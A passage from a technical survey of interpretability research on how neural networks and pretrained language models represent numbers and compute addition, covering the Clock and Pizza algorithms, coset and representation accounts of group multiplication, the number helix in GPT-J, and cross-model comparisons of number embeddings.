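Averaging fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The pairs 10 and 4, and 9 and 3, both average to the centre of the clock face, though their sums are 2 and 0. The Pizza's logits therefore contain a factor that the Clock's do not, and it shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite points:

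logit(c) ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

### Evidence for two algorithms

These formulas make different predictions about trained networks. Under the Pizza, the score of the right answer should depend on the distance a − b. Small changes to the two embeddings should also have the same effect on the output, because the network only uses their sum. Zhong and colleagues turned the predictions into two measures, distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity, and compared a network with constant attention to one with ordinary learned attention:

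| Measure | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity (high for Pizza) | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance (low for Pizza) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The third row comes from deleting everything in the embeddings except the main circles. With only one circle left in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. This one-circle network made errors at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza predicts. The full network avoids these errors by combining circles, including three extra ones on which numbers that are nearly opposite on a main circle are close together.

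Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from constant to fully learned. Networks with mostly constant attention tended towards the Pizza and those with mostly learned attention towards the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition. In wider networks, the switch to the Clock required more learned attention, perhaps because extra width helps the linear layers more than the attention weights. Some networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. All the networks were trained on the same task, so the result looked like a counterexample to universality.

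### The parallel dispute over permutations

Researchers had a similar disagreement about a broader class of tasks. Numbers under modular addition form a group, a set whose elements can be combined in ways that can be undone. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another group, S₅, in which the order of combining elements matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on seven groups and proposed one algorithm for all of them.

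Their algorithm uses representations in the mathematical sense, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element *a* so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock is a special case.

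In Chughtai and colleagues' main S₅ network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the ρ(ab) part of the more important one raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. But which representations the networks learned, and how many, varied across 50 seeds. The researchers took these results as evidence for weak universality, in which networks draw on one family of circuits, and against strong universality, in which they learn the same circuits.

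Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with shuffles of five and six cards and reached a different conclusion. The 24 five-card shuffles that leave the first card in place form a subgroup of S₅, because combining any two of them gives another of the 24. Combining each of the 24 with the same further shuffle gives a coset, such as the set of all shuffles that move the first card to fifth place.

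A neuron can detect whether two shuffles in succession produce a member of this coset. The first shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it puts the first card. The second contributes one of the same values with the opposite sign, depending on which position's card it moves to the fifth place. The two contributions cancel if and only if the combined shuffle moves the first card to the fifth place. Twenty-five such tests, one for each card and place, are enough to identify any shuffle.

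If this account is right, all that matters is whether a total is zero. A ReLU discards negative totals, so an absolute value should work better. When Stander and colleagues made this change in trained networks, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of one input's contributions reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case with one-by-one matrices. In their view, the logits resemble traces only because the networks count how many cosets contain both ab and c.

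Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier teams had seen real but incomplete patterns. Neurons in all the S₅ networks they examined had both the representation pattern and the coset pattern. In their account, the neurons form circuits that each use a small set of vectors that a representation permutes among themselves. This account also explains why networks prefer one four-dimensional representation to another, since a minimal circuit needs 25 neurons for the preferred one and 100 for the other.

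Wu and colleagues tested their explanation and the coset account by converting each into a proof of a network's minimum accuracy that didn't require running every input. The proofs based on their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while those based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any of them. A failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof may underestimate the network's accuracy. But when they repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset account could not hold, the effects had the same direction as in the original results. The success of those interventions was therefore weaker support for the coset account than it had seemed.

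### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The single algorithm that McCracken and colleagues see behind the Clock and the Pizza extends the idea of cosets to modular addition, so it covers the permutation results too. It starts from what they call a simple neuron, whose weights all follow cosines of one frequency f:

- weight from input a: cos(2πf(a − s)/n)
- weight from input b: cos(2πf(b − t)/n)
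- weight to answer c: proportional to cos(2πf(c − s − t)/n)

The shifts s and t set where each wave peaks, and the output shift is their sum. Neurons with different frequencies look unrelated until one relabels the numbers. For f = 17 and n = 59, adding 7 to a number moves it one place round the circle, so listing the numbers as 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on turns the neuron's rapid wave into a single slow one. After this relabelling, neurons from Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs look alike.

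By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a number's remainders for divisors with no common factor determine the number modulo the product of those divisors. If c leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, then c is 10 mod 91. Each remainder defines a coset, and the answer is where the cosets intersect. A prime such as 59 has no smaller divisors except 1, so McCracken and colleagues instead use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers close together on a neuron's circle. For frequency 17, one such set is {c−14, c−7, c, c+7, c+14}. Each frequency gives high scores to a different set of candidates around the right answer, and adding the scores favours the number that all the sets share.

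How many frequencies does this take? Their theorem assumes that the network draws m frequencies uniformly at random and that each adds one clean cosine of equal size to the logits. With probability at least ρ, the right answer then beats every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for n = 59 and nine for n = 5,900. The number required grows as O(log n), and the number found in trained networks fit a logarithmic curve well.

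The bound relies on idealised assumptions. The Pizza's logits are not clean cosines because they include the extra distance factor, and training does not choose every frequency with equal probability. For n = 66, the networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in two-layer networks, frequencies compete within each neuron, and their initial strength and phase determine which one dominates. Random starting weights could therefore make the choice vary from seed to seed. The bound also gives a sufficient number of frequencies, not a necessary one, and does not specify how many neurons each frequency needs.

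Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings are a larger exception. They learn about n/2 frequencies, which is 29 for n = 59. Adding either trainable embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

### Discs, doughnuts and square waves

The same group then challenged the evidence that Clock networks add angles. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied all the neurons of one frequency together, before the ReLU. If every neuron's two input waves have the same phase, the pairs (a, b) fill a flat disc, as the Pizza predicts. If the phases are independent, the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions:

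(cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb))

Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth flattens the torus into the disc. The Clock would instead put the pairs on a circle at this stage.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and found a disc, with over 99% of the variance in two dimensions. They also trained 703 networks of each design. Networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention had very similar phases, concentrated where the two inputs' phases match. An MLP that received the two embeddings side by side produced a torus. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally, and that all these networks implement the same map from a torus to a circle.

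If its embeddings are circles, an MLP that only adds weighted inputs before its first ReLU must produce a torus or a projection of one, whatever it computes afterwards. The finding about learned attention is therefore the informative one, because learned attention could have produced something else but mostly did not. Some neurons in those networks, however, had a component that depends on a + b, as the Clock predicts. The two attention designs also differed clearly in gradient symmetricity, although individual networks overlapped. The results weaken the case for two separate algorithms but do not show that the two designs compute in exactly the same way.

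Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, also found neurons that differ from the simple neuron. In ReLU networks with one hidden layer trained on addition mod 97, the input weights follow near-square waves instead of cosines, but the output phase still equals the sum of the input phases almost exactly. The square shape may suit the ReLU better, since networks built by hand with 256 ReLU neurons reached 98.5% accuracy with square input waves and 97.9% with cosines.

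Swaroop also trained networks with 30% of the labels wrong. Their accuracy on unseen questions was only 0.40%, but new networks built from their frequencies and phases, with ideal waves in place of the learned weights, reached 95.8%. This shows that two networks can share most of what the template specifies and still differ greatly in accuracy.

### What would count against a shared algorithm

How much detail a description of a Clock or Pizza network needs depends on what it has to predict. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is enough to explain why both use several frequencies. Predicting errors takes a more detailed description, because a Pizza network reduced to one circle will fail on numbers nearly opposite each other on that circle, while a Clock network will not.

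Some parts of the template are also easy to satisfy. A cosine is positive on about half its circle, so any neuron with a cosine response is active on an approximate coset, which for n = 59 can contain about 30 numbers. The formal definition even allows an approximate coset to include every number. Finding sinusoids is also weak evidence on its own, because a sum of enough sinusoids can reproduce any function of the numbers mod n.

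The stricter claims of the account are testable: each neuron has one main frequency, its output phase equals the sum of its input phases, and the network uses few frequencies overall. Neurons that need many frequencies would count against the account, as would a loss of accuracy when researchers replace neurons with their fitted waves. McCracken and colleagues ran this replacement test on networks with one to four layers, and accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. In the later layers of transformers, however, they had to add waves in a + b to the fit. Adding terms whenever the fit is poor makes the account harder to refute, so researchers need to choose the permitted terms before the test.

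Networks without clear circles are a good place to look for a counterexample to the proposed universal algorithm. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular only if its first four principal components were almost pure cosine waves. Of the transformers that had learned the task perfectly, 34% of those with one layer passed this test, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. A network that fails the test may still have sinusoidal neurons further on, but one that solved the task without them would be a clear counterexample.

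## The number helix and addition in pretrained models

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add numbers with a version of the Clock. The Clock uses circles, which suit modular addition because its answers wrap around. A model has no obvious need for circles to work out an ordinary sum such as 85 + 47. They tested the models on all 10,000 problems *a* + *b* with *a* and *b* from 0 to 99. Every operand and answer in this range is a single token, so each model has to produce the whole answer in one step. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

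### Fitting the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark first ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 360 and examined the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform across the numbers had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component rose almost linearly from 0 to 99 and then jumped at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. The spectrum is sensitive to how many numbers are included, and the peak at period 2 disappears with 361 numbers instead of 360. They kept period 2 because later tests showed that it affects the answer, and added period 100 because its component was large and people write numbers in base 10.

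These choices give the nine coordinates B(a) of the generalized helix. A matrix C maps them into the residual stream, so that h(a) ≈ C·B(a). To find C at a given layer, they collected the vectors at the position of *a* and used PCA to reduce them from 4,096 dimensions to 100. They then used linear regression to find the matrix that best maps B(a) onto those 100 dimensions, and reversed the PCA step to turn that matrix into C.

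A good fit shows that the helix is present, but not that GPT-J uses it. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore combined the fit with activation patching. In a prompt such as 12 + 5, they replaced the vector for 12 with the point C·B(31) on the fitted helix, rather than the stored vector for 31, and measured how much the logit for 36 rose. If the helix leaves out information that GPT-J uses, the logit rises less than it does with the full vector.

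They compared the helix with the first nine principal components, with the four circles without the line, and with a polynomial of degree nine. They also repeated the test on five other tasks. The table gives the average rise in the right answer's logit at the best layer of GPT-J:

| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
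| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| a mod 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

For addition, the helix restores 86% of the full vector's effect, while PCA with the same number of dimensions, nine, restores 73%. Leaving out the helix's linear component reduces the effect only slightly. One likely reason is that the period-100 circle already gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position.

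However, the helix does not fully capture how GPT-J represents numbers. For a × 1.5, it restores 66% of the effect, while PCA restores 85%, so the model must use some structure that the helix misses. For division, the helix does no better than a polynomial. It does slightly worse than PCA even on x − a = 0, where the model only has to repeat *a*.

Several controls support the result for addition. A helix fitted on 80% of the numbers still beat PCA on the other 20%, while a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. Deleting the helix directions from the vector for *a* harmed addition about as much as deleting the whole vector.

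### From two helices to a sum in GPT-J

A model could compute 85 + 47 on a helix by adding the two numbers' angles on each circle. On the period-10 circle, 85 is at 180° and 47 is at 252°. These add up to 432°, or 72°, which is the position of every number ending in 2. On the period-100 circle, the angles are 306° and 169.2°, which add up to 475.2°, or 115.2°. Both 32 and 132 are at this position, but the helix's linear component separates them.

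Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J carries out the task in four steps:

1. The vectors at the two operands hold helices for *a* and *b*.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b from them.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 and a few heads turn that helix into logits.

At some layers, the nine-dimensional helix for a + b reproduces the effect of the last token's residual stream better than 27 principal components do. To find which components build and use this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark measured two effects for each component. The total effect is the change in the answer when they patch the component's output. The direct effect is the part that reaches the logits without passing through later components.

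Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of these heads mainly pass the operand helices to later MLPs, five write the helix of the sum to the logits, and four do some of both. The MLPs matter more than the heads, and 11 of the 28 MLPs account for 95% of their total effect. From MLP 14 to MLP 18, the helix of the sum explains more of each successive MLP's output, and most of the MLPs' effect passes through later components. After MLP 18, the direct effect on the logits grows.

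About 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, are enough to solve 80% of the prompts when the rest stay at their average values. The input to each of these neurons is roughly

N(a, b) = Σ over t [ cₜ·t + Σ over T of cₜ,T·cos(2π(t − dₜ,T)/T) ]

where *t* is *a*, *b* or a + b, and *T* is again 2, 5, 10 or 100. Putting these fitted inputs in place of the real ones preserved about 75% of the neurons' performance. In MLPs 14 to 18 the terms in *a* and *b* dominate, and in later MLPs the terms in a + b do.

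Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that MLPs 14 to 18 get from one set of terms to the other using the Clock's angle-addition identity, but they could not isolate it in the model. A helix for the sum doesn't settle the question, because the Pizza also ends with a circle for the sum, and any method that finds the right sum and stores it in the model's usual number code would leave the same helix. The patching results show that GPT-J represents the sum before it writes the answer, but the Clock remains a conjecture about how it computes that sum.

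When GPT-J answers an addition problem with a wrong number, that number is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The final logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the right answer also score highly. The logits also tend to fall as numbers get larger, which is consistent with more answers being too low than too high. These errors do not seem to come from failed carrying, because answers that are 10 too low are not significantly more common when the last digits add up to more than 10.

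### What carries over to Pythia and Llama

Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the patching test for operands in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the helix and the circles again beat the other fits for most numbers of dimensions. They also found a helix for the sum at the last token in both models, but it had clearly less effect on the answer in Llama. They suggest that Llama may be able to add in other ways because its MLPs multiply two projections of their input. They traced the heads, MLPs and neurons only in GPT-J.

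They still conclude that all three models use the Clock, because all three have a helix for the sum. This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The three models share a geometry that affects their answers, but the steps that produce the sum are unknown in Pythia and Llama, and one step is unknown even in GPT-J.

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same three models, looking only at the "=" token. They studied 108 quantities involved in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as operands, digits and carries. For each quantity, they compared how well several candidate shapes explained the activations, penalizing more flexible shapes. In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the best shape was either a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, or a torus made from two circles. An ordinary helix is a special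 case of the ribbon, so the result refines the earlier helix finding. The comparison included a helix with a single period but not the generalized helix with four.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a shape reflects the quantity a probe targets or a related one. In 23 × 17, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a circle for that digit might just reflect the model's code for 21. They removed the directions of such related quantities and checked whether the evidence for the shape grew stronger. In 81% of 1,330 cases it did not, including every case that involved an answer digit or a carry. The test's design partly explains this result, since other quantities fully determine an answer digit. Still, the result means that a ring of last digits at the "=" token is weak evidence for a separate mechanism that computes last digits.

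Their interventions also showed a weaker result for Llama. Removing a shape's directions during addition lowered accuracy by an average of 15.0 percentage points in GPT-J, 6.7 in Pythia and 2.0 in Llama. In GPT-J, the shape accounted for 70% of the effect of removing everything the probe had found, compared with only 32% in Llama.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on the four arithmetic operations, with operands up to 300. The circuit they found has much the same outline as the one in GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, six attention heads are enough for addition, and three of them copy the two operands and the operator to the last token. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle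 and late MLP then produce most of the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics, because each of these neurons follows a simple memorised rule and no single algorithm ties the rules together. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of those numbers. Other neurons respond to the remainder of an operand, to a digit pattern or to two equal operands. No single rule can determine that 226 − 68 is 158, but many rules each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and these increases add up.

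They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule, then silenced neurons to test these matches. Silencing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other prompts. In a stronger test, they used the numbers in a prompt to predict which neurons the model needs to answer it. Silencing those neurons hurt performance far more than silencing the same number of others, in all four models. In Pythia, silencing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined.

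The helix predicts much the same results. Suppose a neuron's activity follows cos(2π(a − 2)/5), which is a reading of the period-5 circle. It is most active for the fifth of prompts where *a* leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. Nikankin and colleagues assign a neuron to a rule if at least 60% of the prompts that activate it most obey the rule, so this neuron would score 100%. A neuron that reads the period-100 circle would look like a detector for a range of numbers. Silencing either neuron would mainly harm the model's answers to the prompts that its rule covers.

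Combining many rough rules can also be an algorithm. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem that McCracken and colleagues found in small networks works this way. Each group of neurons boosts a set of candidate answers, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. Those neurons, however, follow a common template, with matching frequencies and phases. It is an open question how many of the heuristics in language models also follow such a template.

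Some evidence suggests that many neurons fit the helix. In GPT-J, the formula for neuron inputs fits more important neurons better than less important ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified fall into groups by period. But Nikankin and colleagues also show neurons that fit the helix poorly. One in layer 29 of Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result is a multiple of 8 and promotes numbers such as 192, 384 and 576. Any position these numbers share on a circle of period 2, 5, 10 or 100 is also occupied by other numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves point out that some of Llama's neurons look unlike those in GPT-J.

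The two groups also tested GPT-J under different conditions. GPT-J answered only 23% of additions correctly when given operands up to 300 and a bare prompt, but 80.5% when given smaller operands and told to output only a number. Both groups based their circuit analysis on prompts the model answered correctly, so they may have studied rather different sets of problems.

The two accounts are compatible for periodic neurons and range neurons, since "heuristic" describes when a single neuron is active and the helix describes what many neurons encode together. The accounts conflict in their stronger claims, but the silencing experiments don't rule out a coherent algorithm, and the patching experiments don't establish that the algorithm is the Clock.

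A follow-up, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), supports the idea that the heuristic neurons are a general part of arithmetic in Llama. It tested three Llama 3 models on the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. The most important neurons overlapped across the three formats, especially among the top 50 to 100 per layer, and they mostly followed the same kinds of rules in each.

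Naganna and colleagues then looked for calculations that a model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. This is good evidence that the formats share neurons, but weaker evidence about how those neurons add, because their activity may already contain the answer by the last token of a successful run.

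### Digits, waves and lines

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) started from the errors Llama 3 8B makes when adding seven numbers. Most of these errors are exact multiples of 10 or 100, so the answer often has only one wrong digit. Levy and Geva proposed that the model represents each digit on its own circle of period 10.

They trained probes to find these circles for the units, tens and hundreds, and tested them on numbers not used in training. The probes recovered every digit for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Accuracy was below 20% in most other bases, and probes for a single circle covering all the numbers succeeded less than 1% of the time. Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, while Llama's puts up to three digits in one token, so the digit code is not just a product of tokenization.

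To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit of 375 should change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, and about half of its answers were close to it. An intervention along a line produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, though the intervention probably leaves other representations of the number unchanged.

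These circles are closely related to the generalized helix. The units circle is the period-10 circle, and the tens circle is a stepped version of the period-100 circle. On the tens circle, every number from 20 to 29 is at 72°, whereas on the smooth period-100 circle 20 is at 72° and 27 is at 97.2°. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that, in GPT-J, 93 falls between 89 and 95 on a period-100 circle fitted without numbers ending in 3. This is slight evidence for the smooth version in GPT-J, although the fit assumed a smooth circle.

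Digit positions can also have their own neurons. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (*Modular Arithmetic*, 2025) looked for neurons that respond to the units, tens or hundreds of a problem, then copied one group's activity from one prompt to another. For example, copying the units group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 should change the answer from 578 to 573. Depending on the digit, these swaps gave exactly the intended answer in 33% to 69% of additions in Llama 3 8B, and in 15% to 34% in Llama 3 70B. Similar groups exist in OLMo 2 7B and in Gemma 2 9B, which reads one digit at a time.

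Baeumel and colleagues present these groups as more structured than a bag of heuristics. The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons, since a rule about last digits would belong to the units group. However, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belong to one of these groups, because the researchers selected neurons for their sensitivity to a digit rather than their effect on the answer. The main tests also left out problems with carries, where the digits cannot be independent.

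Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, divided the work by type of component instead. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.74% of new problems correctly. They then treated each component's contribution to the number logits as a combination of waves. Long waves favour numbers of about the right size, and short waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, favour numbers with the right remainder. Filtering out one kind of wave gave these accuracies:

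| Component filtered | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLPs | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

Without the MLPs' long waves, the model often missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the short waves from attention, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the sum and attention mainly finds its remainders.

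In GPT-J, by contrast, MLPs build the circles as well as the line. The results may differ because the filters act on what a component writes directly to the logits. They could miss a remainder that an early MLP computes and stores in other directions, and that a later attention head writes to the logits. Five of GPT-J's heads do something similar when they pass on the helix of the sum. The models themselves may also differ, since GPT-2-XL had extra training on addition. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-J without such training has the same periods and that its errors are mostly multiples of 10, which is weaker evidence that its MLPs and attention heads divide the work as GPT-2-XL's do.

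They also tested whether the periodic code helps a network learn to add. GPT-2-small reached only 54% accuracy when they trained it on addition from scratch. It reached 100% with all five random seeds when they gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model and initialized all other weights randomly.

The simplest alternative to all these codes is to represent numbers along a line. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), Zhu, Dai and Sui trained probes to predict the logarithm of a number, log₂(x), from a model's hidden state. The predictions of such probes correlate strongly with the true value but rarely recover the exact number. An error of 0.02 in log₂(x) turns 500 into 507.

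The generalized helix includes a line, but the line alone appears too imprecise to explain GPT-J's accuracy at addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers that explained 99.7% of the variance, and added numbers by adding their positions along it. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. They suggest that the helix's circles act as a form of error correction, much as written digits are more reliable than a slide rule.

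### Models that write one digit at a time

Nearly all the evidence for the helix comes from models that treat a short number as one token. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) argues that models with other tokenizers face a different task. Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 read "347 + 231 =" as four tokens and have to output 578 as one token. Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 read it as eight tokens and output 5, 7 and 8 in turn. These digit-by-digit models must compute the first digit before they output anything, but they can compute the last digit later.

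Tokenizers can also affect whether the periodic code develops. When Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition, the periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared if the tokenizer split numbers into three-digit chunks, but not if most numbers were single tokens.

Longer sums in a digit-by-digit model show a different geometry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The activations form a region for each output digit. Threads run through these regions, and each thread contains cases where the digits in a column have the same sum before any carry. The carry, which can be 0, 1 or 2, determines where along the thread a case lies. Most errors occur where a thread crosses from one digit's region to the next, and in these errors the model's carry is off by one. This differs from GPT-J, whose errors on two-digit sums did not suggest carrying.

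The most direct test of Fourier features in a newer model gave a largely negative result. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma4-12B-it, which writes numbers digit by digit and also accepts images. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace where swapping two prompts' activations also swaps their answers. They ranked the directions in this subspace by how closely each matches Fourier features.

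In Llama-3.1-8B, the 11 best-matching directions produced 84% of the effect of the whole subspace. In Gemma, the 11 best produced 23%, the other 11 produced 7%, and only the two halves together produced the full effect. When Juan and colleagues edited the Fourier features directly to change the answer, the intended number became the top prediction 52% of the time in Llama and about 5% of the time in Gemma, which is close to chance.

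Gemma's activations do contain a visible ring with period 10, which emerges around layer 35 of 48. Someone searching for familiar shapes would therefore have counted Gemma as another example of the motif. The tokenizer is an obvious possible explanation for the difference from Llama, but Gemma is also larger, instruction-tuned and able to process images. Comparing two models that differ only in their tokenizers would show how much of the difference comes from tokenizing numbers one digit at a time.

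## How closely number representations agree across models

Juan and colleagues found the difference between Gemma and Llama by intervening on both models. Two larger studies instead compare the number embeddings of many models, and reach different conclusions about how much the models share. A token's input embedding is the same in every context because no layer has processed it yet.

### Eight models with the same frequencies

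In *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. These families have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so each model has one vector for each of the same 1,000 numbers. For every pair of models, they used RSA to correlate the cosine similarities between numbers in one model with those in the other. They did the same with 1,000 random tokens found in all eight vocabularies. Every pair agreed more on the numbers than on the random tokens, although the Phi models matched the others less closely.

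A high RSA score doesn't show which part of the number code the models share. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in the hidden layers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Differences in the logarithm of the number explained 55% to 63% of the variance in these distances, and the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. Two models could therefore get a high score because both represent size, even if only one of them represents last digits. The test could hardly have detected a code for last digits, because every number it used from 10 upwards ends in 0 or 5.

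Llama and Mistral also behaved differently despite this shared geometry. Cacioli asked each model to pick the larger of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama needed a difference of about 20% to tell them apart, which is within the human range, but Mistral showed no such threshold.

In their second comparison, Štefánik and colleagues examined the periodic part directly. They reduced each model's number embeddings with PCA, took a Fourier transform across the numbers and ranked the frequencies by strength. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models. Two random selections of 63 would share fewer than ten.

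However, they chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff that gave perfect agreement. Agreement falls with longer lists, and beyond about 250 frequencies it is higher for the random tokens than for the numbers. The comparison shows that the models share many strong frequencies, but it ignores the order of the frequencies within the list.

### A probe made of waves

The same group had earlier designed a probe to test whether the waves carry exact values. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, gave each candidate number *n* the score

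score(n) = (W_out·sₙ) · (W_in·x)

Here x is the embedding to decode and sₙ is a fixed list of sines and cosines of *n* at many frequencies. Training sets the matrices W_in and W_out, and the probe outputs the number with the highest score.

This design lets the probe identify numbers that were absent from its training data. An ordinary classifier couldn't, because a model has only one embedding for each number, so holding out the embedding for 487 leaves the classifier with no example of that class. The sinusoidal probe already has the waves for 487, so it can identify the number if its embedding follows the same pattern as the others.

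Kadlčík and colleagues split the numbers into 20 groups and tested the probe on each held-out group in turn, in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The probe recovered nearly all the held-out numbers in almost every model, and did better than probes based on a straight line, a logarithm or binary digits. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on embeddings in shuffled order.

The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings are much less sinusoidal. It got only 0.05% of additions wrong, while the smaller 7B and 13B versions, which do have sinusoidal embeddings, got 1.12% and 0.21% wrong. A model can therefore add accurately without sinusoidal input embeddings, though its later layers might still represent numbers in a circle.

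Štefánik and colleagues left out models above 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits, so they did not test this exception. A later version of their study, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, calls the representations "almost perfectly universal", which is too strong if it is meant to cover every language model.

They also fitted sinusoidal probes to the hidden layers of six models, using numbers in recipes, dates, diagnostic codes and mathematical word problems. The probes recovered over 70% of held-out numbers in all but three cases, and over 90% in most. Most of the weak results came from the first and last layers. In three models, a probe fitted on every layer except one middle layer recovered numbers from that layer with 95% to 100% accuracy. Each model therefore uses much the same number code through most of its depth. The residual stream helps to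 preserve this code by carrying vectors forward.

The details of the code vary between models. In the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B, the probe needs very few large weights, while in OLMo 2 7B and Phi 4 15B the weights are spread more widely. Each probe is also specific to one model. The probes' success in several models shows that these models have the same type of code, but the strength of each frequency may differ between them.

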